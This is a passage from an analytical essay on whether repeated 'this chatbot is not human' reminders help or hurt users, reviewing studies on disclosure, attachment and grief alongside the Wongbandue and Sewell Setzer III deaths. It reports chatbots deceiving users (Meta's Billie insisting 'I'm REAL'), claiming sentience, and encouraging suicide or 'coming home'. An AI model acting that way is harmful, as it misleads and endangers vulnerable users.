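Good figures on how many users think a human is typing are hard to find, and the usual kind of survey is bound to undercount these users. The Elon pollsters first asked people whether they use language models such as ChatGPT, and questioned only those who said yes. Someone who thinks the chatbot they are messaging is a woman in New York will answer no. Manoli and colleagues likewise recruited people as users of ChatGPT or Replika. Studies like these find that users know they are talking to a machine partly because people had to know it to be included.

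### People who did not know

Thongbue Wongbandue would probably have said that he didn't use AI. He was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had never fully recovered his mental focus after a stroke and had recently got lost walking in his neighbourhood. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), describes his messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. The chatbot flirted with him and proposed that they meet. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied "I'm REAL", and when he asked where she lived, it gave him a street address and a door code. On 25 March 2025 he fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train to New York, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

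Meta had put a notice at the top of the chat saying that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate. Billie's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under Billie's name, while a blue check mark, Meta's sign that a profile is authentic, appeared next to Billie's picture.

Wongbandue's case is the best argument I know of for telling users more than once that a chatbot is not human. The opening notice had scrolled out of sight, and his memory and judgement were failing. He believed the chatbot was human, so the worry about upsetting people who already know doesn't apply to him.

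His case gives much weaker support for a reminder every three hours. The whole transcript is about a thousand words long, so a timed reminder might never have appeared. He needed the truth when he asked for it. His daughter Julie thinks he would probably have doubted that anyone was waiting for him in New York if the chatbot hadn't told him it was real. Meta's internal rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people. Laestadius, the GUARD Act and Washington's law all target such claims.

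Nobody can be sure that a truthful answer would have stopped him. His wife and daughter both tried to talk him out of the trip and failed, but neither knew that Billie was a chatbot. His wife suspected robbers, and the family learned the truth only when they looked at his phone the next day.

Ordinary businesses can cause the same confusion. In *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review for physicians, Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2025) note that some organisations let customers assume they are dealing with a human. New York's companion law exempts customer service bots, so it wouldn't help those customers. People who know that no human is typing can still misjudge what a chatbot can do for them. Monteith and colleagues warn that people with mental illness may not understand what it can't do, such as provide care in a crisis.

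Young children may be more deeply confused. Turkle says AI is affecting "basic childhood processes of distinguishing people from inanimate objects". Kitson reports that researchers have interviewed parents whose children are convinced there is a person inside the computer or phone, though such interviews can't show how common this is. A written notice is no use to a child who can't read, and a spoken one might not work if the child thinks the voice belongs to the person inside. The state laws put such children in the same category as 17-year-olds, who are much more likely to know what a chatbot is.

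People with delusions about a chatbot are a harder case for supporters of reminders than they first appear. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, all of whom showed signs of delusional thinking in their logs. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of human labellers about as well as the humans' labels matched one another. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and these messages tended to appear near others that affirmed the relationship. One user, who was in love with the chatbot and thought that AI was sentient, died by suicide while messaging it.

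Someone who believes an AI has become sentient already knows it is an AI. A reminder that it isn't human doesn't contradict that belief, and may even fit it, because a new form of mind isn't supposed to be human. One user kept pasting the same ritual text into new conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality, and the chatbot claimed that this had built a kind of "symbolic consciousness". Better wording might not help much either, because psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change when evidence conflicts with them.

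Regulating what the chatbot says about itself is more promising. New York's second law will forbid chatbots to suggest to minors that they are alive or capable of human emotions, which would remove one source of the belief instead of contradicting it every few hours. The logs can't be used to estimate how many users need this protection, because Moore and colleagues sought out people whom chatbots had harmed, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs with no evidence of delusion.

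### Why "most users know" does not settle the matter

Laestadius said on WUWM that "most people" are very aware that they are talking to an AI. I expect she is right, but a rule can still be worth having for the people who aren't aware, just as restaurants warn about peanuts even though most diners aren't allergic to them.

Suppose a companion app has a million users and 99% of them know that no human is typing. (These numbers are invented, as nobody has the real ones.) The other 10,000 are mistaken. If the 990,000 who know merely find a reminder pointless, it does little harm and is probably worthwhile. If it seriously distresses even 1% of them, it hurts 9,900 people, about as many as it could possibly correct. When most users already know, even a low rate of distress can affect many people, but their knowing doesn't show that reminders distress any of them. The case against reminders therefore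 depends on the later steps of the argument, about confiding and distress.

Mistaken users who read and believe a clear opening notice don't need to see it again. Repetition helps people who missed or forgot the notice. A permanent label could also help many of them, though the tiny one under Billie's name evidently wasn't enough.

The share of users who are mistaken must differ a lot between products. People seek out Replika, download it and give it a name, whereas Billie's messages appeared in the same inbox as those from Wongbandue's family and his friends in Thailand. Alison Lee, a former researcher at Meta, told Horwitz that chatbots seem even more human when they are put in a place that users have learned to treat as personal. California's rule for adults allows for this difference, since it requires a notice only where a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person. But the rule might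 not require one for Billie, because a reasonable person might see the letters "AI" under its name, which Wongbandue could no longer make sense of.

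## Do people confide more because it is a machine?

For reminders to make people more attached to a chatbot, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The reminder brings back to mind the fact that the chatbot is a machine.
2. The user therefore expects it not to judge them or gossip about them.
3. Feeling safer, the user confides more than they would have without the reminder.
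4. Confiding more deepens their attachment.

In some experiments, people opened up more when they thought no human was listening, and surveys have found that confiding and attachment are correlated. But none of the studies below tested whether reminding people who already knew they were talking to a machine made them confide more.

### Telling secrets to a computer

Many users say they find it easier to talk to something that won't judge them. Haque and Rubya (2023), in *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, analysed 6,245 app-store reviews of ten mental health apps and found that the judgement-free setting made users more comfortable sharing sensitive information. But reviews can't show that these users would have said less to a human.

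In the best-known experiment on this question, in 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California recruited 239 adults for a simulated clinic appointment, according to Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*. The interviewer was a "virtual human", an animated character on a screen. Some participants thought a computer alone ran the character, and others thought a person controlled it. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reported that those who thought they were speaking only to a computer answered more openly and were less afraid of disclosing things. Lucas's team attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

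*It's Only a Computer*, a related paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the same laboratory, separated the effect of what participants believed about the character from the effect of what actually controlled it. Either software or a hidden person ran the character, regardless of what participants believed. Those who believed it was a computer felt less resistance to disclosing and made less effort to look good. The paper reports that the real operator affected only how usable people found the system.

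This is good evidence that believing no human is present can make people more candid. But the study used a health interview, where the truth is often embarrassing, and USC Today, the university's news site, stressed that people were more honest about embarrassing symptoms. The study also compared the computer with a stranger watching from behind a cartoon face, which might put people off more than an ordinary human conversation would. If so, the computer didn't make anyone unusually open.

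Apart from any fear of judgement, people may confide in machines because they think their information will be more secure. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), a research review, describes the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb about what machines are like. Sundar and colleagues found that people were more likely to disclose information to a chatbot than to a human because they believed a machine would handle it more securely.

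Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) studied whether people feel better or worse after confiding in a chatbot than after confiding in a person. Existing theory gave no clear answer, as one of them explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Their experiment had 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article on the ethics of artificial empathy. Participants talked about either feelings or facts with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a person. Talking about feelings brought the same emotional, relational and psychological benefits whether people thought their partner was a chatbot or a person.

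This gives some support to Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, since it suggests that confiding in a machine can build a connection much as confiding in a person does. But believing that the partner was a machine didn't make the connection any stronger.

### A chatbot called Sam

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite of Lucas's. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting.

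Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, so their beliefs about the two chatbots were probably similar. This makes the experiment more relevant to reminders, which make a chatbot's nature more prominent without changing what an informed user believes. Participants said less to the chatbot whose name identified it as one. If reminders work in the same way, they should make people confide slightly less.

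That conclusion rests on only 22 people, and Laban told Dolan that the effects weren't dramatic. The main measure was the number of words, and someone can write at length about their job without confiding anything. Participants' answers to D12 were shorter but expressed stronger emotions, which is arguably closer to what Campos-Castillo means by sharing intimate details. The questions were also fairly tame, about subjects such as work, physical health and personal goals. The results of both experiments could be right if people talk more freely with a human about ordinary things but prefer a machine for things they are ashamed of.

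A larger experiment found almost no difference in how personal people's answers were, whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had German university students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner, whose answers were written in advance, some by people and some by a language model. The part of the research that compared the AI and human labels included 334 students.

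The students who thought they were talking to an AI wrote answers about 8% shorter, averaging 182 words instead of 198. The researchers also used software to measure how much of each answer consisted of words about the self, emotions and other people, and both groups scored about 34. Students therefore revealed slightly less overall to the supposed AI, because their answers were equally personal but shorter.

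These students were young, and the researchers excluded anyone with mental health difficulties. Each student also met their partner only once, for about 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same Replika every night for a year might react differently. Still, Lucas's finding that people tell machines more does not always hold.

### What could a reminder add?

All these experiments compare people who believe they are talking to a machine with people who believe they are talking to a human. A user who already knows that Replika is software doesn't switch between these beliefs when reminded. Evaluating the law requires comparing users who know this and have just been reminded with users who know it but haven't just been reminded.

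Lucas's results give no reason to expect that people who already believe they are talking to a computer would reveal more if they were reminded of it during the interview. Participants opened up because they thought nobody was watching, and people who already think so have no such fear for a reminder to remove.

So even if people confide in chatbots because they are machines, it doesn't follow that reminding them of this makes them confide more. That conclusion is harder to defend alongside the claim that attached users already know they are talking to a machine, because a reminder can add less when people already have the fact firmly in mind.

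The argument could still hold if users partly lose sight of the fact that the chatbot is a machine. Some of the Replika users in the 2022 study by Laestadius and colleagues felt guilty about neglecting their chatbot and thought it had needs. Someone who feels this way might hold things back to avoid burdening or disappointing it. A reminder could then restore their sense that there is nobody to disappoint.

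There is a little evidence that familiarity can make a chatbot feel less safe. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot presented as a stranger with one presented as familiar. People felt more anonymous and less judged with the stranger. A companion chatbot that remembers what a user has confided may therefore lose some of the advantage that a machine starts with.

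But this version of the argument holds only if users drift into treating the chatbot as a person, as Assembly member Bores said they do. If it is right, a reminder will also interrupt that drift, as Bores hoped. The user might then become more candid but less fond of the chatbot, and the effect on attachment would depend on which change was larger.

In one experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, students rated their closeness to a partner by choosing among nine pictures of increasingly overlapping circles. Those who thought the partner was an AI scored 0.45 points lower on average than those who thought it was human. In the other experiment, where everyone thought the partner was human, students who gave more personal answers felt only slightly closer. The correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance. As a rough comparison, if that correlation is taken at face value, a student would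 have to go from average to about the top 2% in how personal their answers were to gain 0.45 points.

This calculation favors the theory, because it treats the correlation as if confiding caused the closeness. It is also only loosely relevant to reminders, since people learn more from being told that a stranger is an AI than from being told again that Replika is one. But it suggests that a reminder would have to increase confiding a great deal to outweigh even a modest loss of closeness.

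### Does confiding deepen attachment?

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, a 2026 paper on humanlike machines, cites pooled evidence from many studies linking disclosure among humans to liking and closeness. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies to chatbots a model of intimacy in which people feel closer to someone they have confided in when the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. A companion chatbot that reliably responds with warmth could easily have this effect, at least while the user takes the warmth seriously.

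How close users feel to a chatbot may depend more on what it reveals about "itself" than on what they reveal. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues where everyone thought the partner was human, students felt closer to partners whose answers were more personal (a correlation of 0.24). They also gave those partners more personal answers. The paper's discussion links the students' own disclosure to closeness too, but in the results section this link wasn't statistically significant.

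Operators therefore have more direct ways to get people to confide than reminding them that the chatbot is not human. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* describes experiments in which people disclosed more to chatbots that made small talk or shared things about themselves. Lawmakers worried about confiding would do better to address these features first. New York's second law partly does so by banning unprompted questions about a minor's feelings.

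#### Following users for a month

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American adults who already had companions on Replika or Character.AI. They measured several aspects of confiding separately, including how much users said, how intimate it was and how willing they were to say it.

Users who told their companion more intimate things reported a more intense relationship and were more likely to say they would be troubled by losing access to it. These links held when the researchers controlled for the other aspects of confiding. Being upset at losing the chatbot is a large part of attachment, so this supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo. But the intimacy of what users said didn't predict their scores on the researchers' separate attachment scale, though willingness to confide did. Users who confided a larger amount reported a less intense relationship,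 other things being equal.

The researchers then invited some of these users to talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. Of the 110 who began, 84 remained in the last week. Confiding no longer consistently predicted the chatbot's psychological impact, but engagement, meaning how actively people took part in the exchange, predicted it every week. The average intimacy of what people disclosed rose from 3.8 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale between the first and last weeks. Average attachment dipped, then returned to its starting level of about 4.6.

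The month-long study weakens the case that confiding drives attachment but doesn't rule it out. If confiding built attachment quickly, both averages should have risen. But four conversations may be too few to show an effect, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The researchers also define engagement partly as mutual disclosure, so that measure may hide some of the effect of confiding.

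#### Who confides, and who is unhappy?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, and these users reported lower well-being than the others. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively and among those who were more willing to confide in them.

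Being more willing to confide went with lower well-being among users who mainly wanted companionship (a coefficient of about −0.30), but with slightly higher well-being among users with other main purposes (0.08). So the results don't suggest that confiding in a chatbot is bad for everyone. The difference appeared in only one version of the analysis. When the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot, instead of their stated main purpose, the effect of confiding was smaller and not statistically significant.

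Unhappy people have more to confide, so these figures don't show that confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy. When the researchers analysed chats that users had donated, emotional distress came up in 60.8% of the highly disclosive conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. Many of these people were presumably unhappy before they opened the app. People with fewer close friends and relatives also confided more, and having few close ties is itself linked to lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues say their data can't establish cause and effect.

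They measured well-being rather than attachment. A person can be strongly attached to a chatbot and fairly content, or lonely and indifferent to it. Even a proven effect of confiding on well-being would therefore not establish the last step of the argument, from confiding to attachment. Haque and Rubya did find that some users of mental health apps became overly attached, but they blamed the chatbots' constant availability and convenience.

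A better test would randomly assign some companion users to talk about private troubles and others to talk about films, then compare their attachment after a few months. Ho, Hancock and Miner came closest by comparing conversations about feelings with conversations about facts, but their experiment wasn't designed to track attachment over months. Encouraging vulnerable people to confide in a chatbot for that long would also raise ethical problems.

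Zhang and colleagues also worry about people confiding in chatbots, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion about reminders. They recommend that systems which encourage disclosure make it explicit that the chatbot "is not a person", has no feelings or experience, and cannot replace human care. They didn't test this advice, but it shows that someone can think confiding in a chatbot is risky without thinking that reminders increase the risk.

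### Who else might read it?

Campos-Castillo argues that chatbot users lack the legal confidentiality that a therapist's patients have. This privacy argument doesn't depend on attachment, because a leak could hurt someone who had never grown fond of the chatbot. But the argument still depends on reminders making people confide more, and there is no direct evidence that they do.

The comparison with a therapist is fair for people who use a chatbot in place of therapy. It is less clearly fair for people who would otherwise have told a friend, because friends generally have no professional duty of confidentiality either. But friends don't usually keep a word-for-word record. In the Character.AI study, 237 people agreed to download their chat histories and give them to the researchers for $20 each. The files contained 464,687 messages, almost 2,000 per person. Someone who stole such a file would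 learn things its owner might never have told anyone else.

Campos-Castillo told Higley that people feel safe confiding in a chatbot "unless there is a privacy breach". Users may not think about that exception. If they follow the machine heuristic that Sundar and colleagues described, they confide partly because they assume that a machine will keep their information safe, though a chatbot may not.

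Some users may wrongly take "not communicating with a human" in New York's notice to mean that no human will ever see what they write. The notice doesn't cover who can read the conversation later. An operator is allowed to add that it stores the conversation and that a therapist's duty of confidentiality doesn't apply, and users who read this would probably confide less.

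## Can a reminder cause distress or suicidal thoughts?

Even if reminders don't lead anyone to confide more, they might still upset people. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo make a mild claim of this kind, that reminders may sadden isolated users. They also make a much graver one, that a reminder might lead a vulnerable user to think of suicide as a way to reach the chatbot. (In the United States, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.)

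### The bittersweet paradox

The mild claim draws on *Finding love in algorithms* (2024), by Han Li and Renwen Zhang of the National University of Singapore. They analysed more than 35,000 screenshots and posts from r/Replika, the Reddit forum where Laestadius and colleagues had earlier searched for posts about mental health. Users there often share screenshots of conversations with a short comment. Li and Zhang used software to sort the conversations into types, such as intimate behaviour, self-disclosure and communication breakdowns, and to detect six emotions in users' posts: joy, love, sadness, fear, anger and surprise.

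Yale Scientific's *Love in the Digital Age*, which includes interviews with both researchers, reports that during intimate exchanges users were torn between feeling loved and feeling sad that this love existed only in a virtual space.

The researchers inferred emotions from users' posts instead of asking users how they felt, and people tend to post the conversations that moved them. The pattern across thousands of posts could also appear if some users mostly felt loved, others mostly felt sad, and few felt both at once. Still, the finding fits what users say in interviews, and it would be surprising if nobody felt both.

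Li and Zhang did not study reminders. The closest they come is Li's remark to Yale Scientific that "seemingly non-human moments" may make users realise they are talking to a machine. But many such moments presumably occur when the chatbot makes a mistake, such as misunderstanding the user, who may then be sad about the mistake as well as about talking to a machine.

The sadness also appeared in intimate conversations, where the illusion is presumably strongest. This suggests that many users think about the chatbot's artificiality without being reminded. A reminder would then bring up a familiar sorrow. It might hurt each time, or users might be so used to the thought that they hardly notice, and an analysis of forum posts can't show which.

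### Is it the reminder or the loneliness?

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They set aside transcripts that were pure storytelling and labelled the remaining 114 message by message. They counted a harm only if they could link it to the chatbot or the user's relationship with it, so a user reporting a bad day at work didn't qualify. They found such harms in 12 transcripts, including sadness in five and loneliness in two.

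One participant was afraid of losing her boyfriend and had been asking her companion, a persona called Gackt, for advice. She told it that confiding in an AI made her sad, since she felt she didn't "have anyone else to turn to". (The researchers lightly paraphrased users' messages to protect their privacy.)

This is very close to the sadness that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe. New York's reminder can't have prompted it, because all the conversations took place between August 2023 and August 2025, and the law took effect in November 2025. She attributed her sadness to having nobody else. Someone with several close friends could have asked the same chatbot the same question without getting upset.

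A comforting conversation with a companion called Hush made another participant aware of being lonely. The participant wrote, "I didn't realize how lonely I felt until I started talking with you". Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a reminder would have the same effect.

A third participant's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist. She replied that she was beginning to hate herself and couldn't afford one. Almost everyone would consider this good advice, but it reminded her of help she couldn't get. A notice that the chatbot is not human could hurt in the same way, by reminding users of the human company they lack.

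So the sadness seems to come mostly from the loneliness, and the reminder is one of many things that can set it off. The reminder can still do harm, just as telling a widow every three hours that her husband is dead would make her day worse, even though it didn't cause her bereavement. But if loneliness is the main cause, removing reminders would leave these users as lonely as before, and other things, including a pleasant chat, would still remind them of it.

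The sadness also may not always be a harm. Nguyen and colleagues counted the comment to Hush as a harm, but a person who has just noticed how lonely they are might call an old friend or spend even more time with Hush. The transcripts don't show which happened.

#### Could a reminder make someone feel better?

Some users suffer because they think the chatbot has feelings. In the study by Laestadius and colleagues, one user felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika by being negative. Others saw their Replika say it wanted to die. In chats donated to Nguyen and colleagues, one user apologised to a companion for not making enough time for it.

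The sentence about emotion in New York's unenacted bill A6767 might comfort users who fear they have harmed a companion, but sadden users who want the companion to love them. The same person could easily have both the fear and the wish.

In one case from the 2022 study, learning about the software did help. A Replika user noticed that the chatbot had changed and concluded that "even their Replika" hated them. They then read on the forum that the company had released an update, and were thankful to have found out. For this user, thinking of Replika as a product under a company's control was much less painful than thinking it hated them.

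### When a companion stops being itself

Laestadius also cites the distress of Replika users when the chatbot's erratic behaviour broke the illusion. She told WUWM that some users described feeling suicidal because the chatbot had acted so far outside what they expected.

Replika's erratic behaviour in the 2022 study was often extreme. One user's Replika switched rapidly between affection and cruelty. It said that AI would take over the planet and that it could steal the user's soul, then said it no longer loved them and was talking to other people. Another user, who was close to self-harm and had no "real people" to talk to, got unhelpful replies. Some users shared screenshots of Replika encouraging suicide.

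The clearest mention of suicidality in the published paper follows a pricing change. In late 2020 Luka, the company that makes Replika, moved many free features into a paid subscription. Several users who couldn't afford it said they were struggling, and some mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. One described crying themselves to sleep after losing the one friend who would never leave. These users had lost access to something they relied on, which is a different experience from learning that it was artificial.

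Later research on updates has found similar grief. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews work in which he and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after Replika's makers removed erotic roleplay, and from before and after OpenAI replaced an earlier ChatGPT model with GPT-5. Both changes made users angry or unhappy, but Replika's users expressed more sadness, showed more signs of poor mental health, and more often described the companion's persona as completely lost. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version.

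The same researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, and other things such as a favourite app, car, game character or beloved pet. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing the companion as by losing the app, car or game character. But they expected to mourn the companion more than anything else they were asked about except the pet. People aren't always good at predicting their own grief, but the Reddit posts suggest that these users weren't exaggerating much.

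Even changes that companies make for safety can have this effect. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) lists safety interventions, along with updates and shutdowns, among the events that end users' relationships with companions. According to the paper, these users get no closure and report grief comparable to losing a person. Lawmakers who want to protect users from companions should consider the risk of causing such grief.

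#### How much is a notice like an update?

A notice takes seconds to read and leaves the companion's name, memories and manner unchanged, so the user can carry on where they left off. After an update, the user may never get the old companion back. The people in these studies were grieving for the companion they had lost, and many of them knew that a company controlled it. One accused Luka's developers of "lobotomizing" the friends of lonely and depressed people. These users' grief shows how much the companion mattered to them, but they hadn't just discovered that it wasn't human.

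A notice is also harder to take personally. A user whose chatbot says it no longer loves them experiences that as rejection, whereas an operator's standard notice goes to every user in the same words. After the first time, the notice is predictable too. De Freitas draws on attachment theory, which holds that people grow anxious and seek more reassurance when someone they rely on responds inconsistently. An unexplained change in a chatbot's personality fits that description better than a notice that always appears after three hours.

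Some of the other complaints are closer to what a reminder might provoke. Luka added scripted therapy exercises to Replika, so the companion sometimes spoke the company's words. One user blamed the scripts for a decline in their mental health and felt that Replika was no longer the "friend" that had eased their loneliness. A legal notice in the companion's voice would have the same flaw, although it would be much shorter and appear less often.

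Even a brief lapse can hurt someone who is already upset. One man in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it responded by asking his name. Furious and heartbroken, he demanded that it "pretend" to be human for once. He obviously knew it was a machine, but he wanted it to keep up the act while he was in pain, and its question spoiled that by ignoring what he had just written. The researchers found this kind of distress in eight of the 114 transcripts, when a chatbot fell out of its role.

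If a three-hour reminder had appeared instead, it too would have left his news unacknowledged, and he might have reacted just as badly. But if it had appeared in a separate box with the operator's name on it, he might have blamed the operator and kept talking to his companion.

The comparison therefore supports a fairly narrow warning that a notice breaking character at a bad moment could hurt someone already in distress, particularly if it seems to come from the companion. Nothing in the research on updates suggests that a short notice would cause nearly as much grief as an update.

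### Sewell Setzer III

The researchers' more serious fear is that a user might try to join a chatbot by dying. The closest case is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI. The most detailed official account of his death is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida that let part of the lawsuit go ahead. At that stage the judge has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the order is not a finding about what happened.

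According to the order, Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to personas from *Game of Thrones*, especially one called Daenerys Targaryen. He became withdrawn, left his basketball team and did worse at school. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the Daenerys persona and that they both got "really depressed" when apart. A therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In late February his parents took away his phone because they were worried about his mental health and behaviour.

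He found the phone five days later and wrote to the Daenerys chatbot that he would "come home" to her. It asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came home right then, it urged him to. He died shortly afterwards.

Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the order describes several difficulties in Setzer's life without showing how much any of them contributed. But in the exchange, he spoke of joining the persona in some other place. He had used similar language in another conversation quoted in the order, where he called the world he was in cruel but promised to keep living and trying to get back to her. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo therefore have good reason to take the wish to join a chatbot seriously, because a real user expressed it.

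But in the messages the order quotes, the chatbot stays in character throughout and speaks as if there were a home for Setzer to come to. Nobody tells him that Daenerys isn't real, so the messages do nearly the opposite of what a reminder does.

Setzer's death has raised fears about reminders, but it has also become an argument for them. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, his mother, Garcia (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never said "I am not human" or told him to talk to a human who could help. According to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, supporters of the GUARD Act, which would require chatbots to tell all users that they are not human, point to chatbots that have encouraged minors to take their own lives.

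Garcia has the stronger argument, at least for conversations about suicide. A chatbot that stays in character while a user talks about dying may treat a suicide plan as part of the story. It has to break character to refer the user to help, as crisis protocols require. Breaking character may carry risks in general, but they are smaller than the risk of staying in character when a user talks about suicide.

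#### Did he see a disclaimer?

Character.AI already told users that its characters weren't real. Kevin Roose, who reported on the death for The New York Times, wrote that Setzer knew there was no human on the other side of the screen. A message above all his chats reminded him that everything the characters said was made up.

Unlike a repeated reminder, a permanent label like this one is easy to stop noticing. It didn't prevent Setzer's attachment, which fits the researchers' claim that knowing the truth isn't enough. There is no sign that it upset him. The characters may have undermined the label, since Garcia's complaint alleges that many insisted they were real people when users asked.

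Neither the court order, nor Garcia's testimony, nor Roose's reporting describes a reminder that appeared shortly before Setzer's death or any reaction to one. But the public record is incomplete. Tech Justice Law's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025), a magazine article that the parents' lawyers reposted, reports that Garcia recovered only some of her son's chats by resetting his password. Garcia testified that her lawyers have read further statements he made in his last minutes, but that she hasn't been allowed to see them because the company claims them as trade secrets. We can't be certain what those messages contain, but nobody who has described them publicly has mentioned a reminder.

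### "I will shift"

In her interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo mentioned a Washington Post report that two teenagers who died, Setzer and Juliana Peralta, had each written "I will shift" over and over in their notebooks. Futurism's *Reality Check* reports that Peralta had become infatuated with a Character.AI chatbot called Hero several months before her death in 2023. Her family alleges that the chatbot discouraged her from reaching out to other people and encouraged her to keep coming back.

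"Shifting" means moving into an alternate reality. An online community devoted to it has a large following on TikTok and its own Reddit forum, where, according to Campos-Castillo, members describe chatbots as a tool that can help them shift. Someone who believes in shifting might well think a companion chatbot's fictional world is a real place they could reach.

Campos-Castillo says it is unclear how the notes, the community and the chatbots are connected. An interest in shifting might have led the teenagers to use chatbots in riskier ways, or stress and mental health problems might have drawn them to both shifting and chatbots. Tech Justice Law, which represents Setzer's parents, alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide and to "shifting" dimensions. If that is right, the chatbot encouraged the idea, whoever first raised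 it.

None of these explanations involves a reminder. The notes suggest that two teenagers were thinking about other realities. This makes it more plausible that a badly worded message could encourage such thoughts, but the notes don't show that any message did.

### Could a reminder have this effect?

A reminder could have the effect Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear only if the user believed that the companion exists somewhere else, took the reminder to mean that they can't reach it from here, and concluded that dying would get them there. Setzer seems to have come to think of another place without a reminder, as far as the record shows. A reminder might still reinforce that kind of thinking in someone.

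Much would depend on the reminder's wording. The researchers worry about users hearing that a companion can't be reached "in this reality", but New York requires only a statement that the companion is not human. A user who believes in other worlds could accept that and still believe that Daenerys is waiting in hers. Describing the companion as a computer program, as Bill A6767 does, leaves less room for this belief, because it is harder to think of a program as waiting in another world. That description might also be more painful to read, so the wording that best counters the wish to join the chatbot may also be the most likely to cause ordinary sadness.

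A reminder could also add to the risk of suicide by driving someone away from a chatbot that was helping them. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives, and a user in the 2022 study called it a "lifeline". These are users' own accounts, and nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. But if talking to a chatbot does help some people through a crisis, a reminder that makes one of them close the app could do real harm, even if that person never wanted to join the chatbot. Users whose chatbot is encouraging them to harm themselves, though, would be safer if they stopped talking to it.

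The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that reminders are safe. Suppose researchers randomly split a million users into two equal groups and sent reminders to only one. At the American suicide rate of roughly 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, about 70 people in the group without reminders would die by suicide within a year. If reminders raised the risk by a tenth, about 77 would die in the other group. Those seven extra deaths would matter, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more often than not. Researchers would be more likely to detect an effect on suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than suicides.

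## Has anyone tested whether reminders work?

Nobody seems to have published a trial of repeated reminders, in either companion or general-purpose chatbots. Such a trial would randomly assign users to see reminders or not, then compare the two groups after some weeks of chatting. Until someone runs one, the hope that reminders weaken attachment and the fear that they hurt people are both educated guesses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, recommends an opening notice as a basic safeguard but warns that disclosure alone may not be enough to address misplaced emotional attachment.

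The closest experiments all have important gaps. Several tested a notice or label, but on people who had no relationship with the chatbot. One measured attachment over four weeks, but it changed the chatbot's manner rather than adding a notice.

### A banner that told people what they knew

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the closest test of a notice. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner that stayed on the screen throughout. A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to persuade them with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade them.

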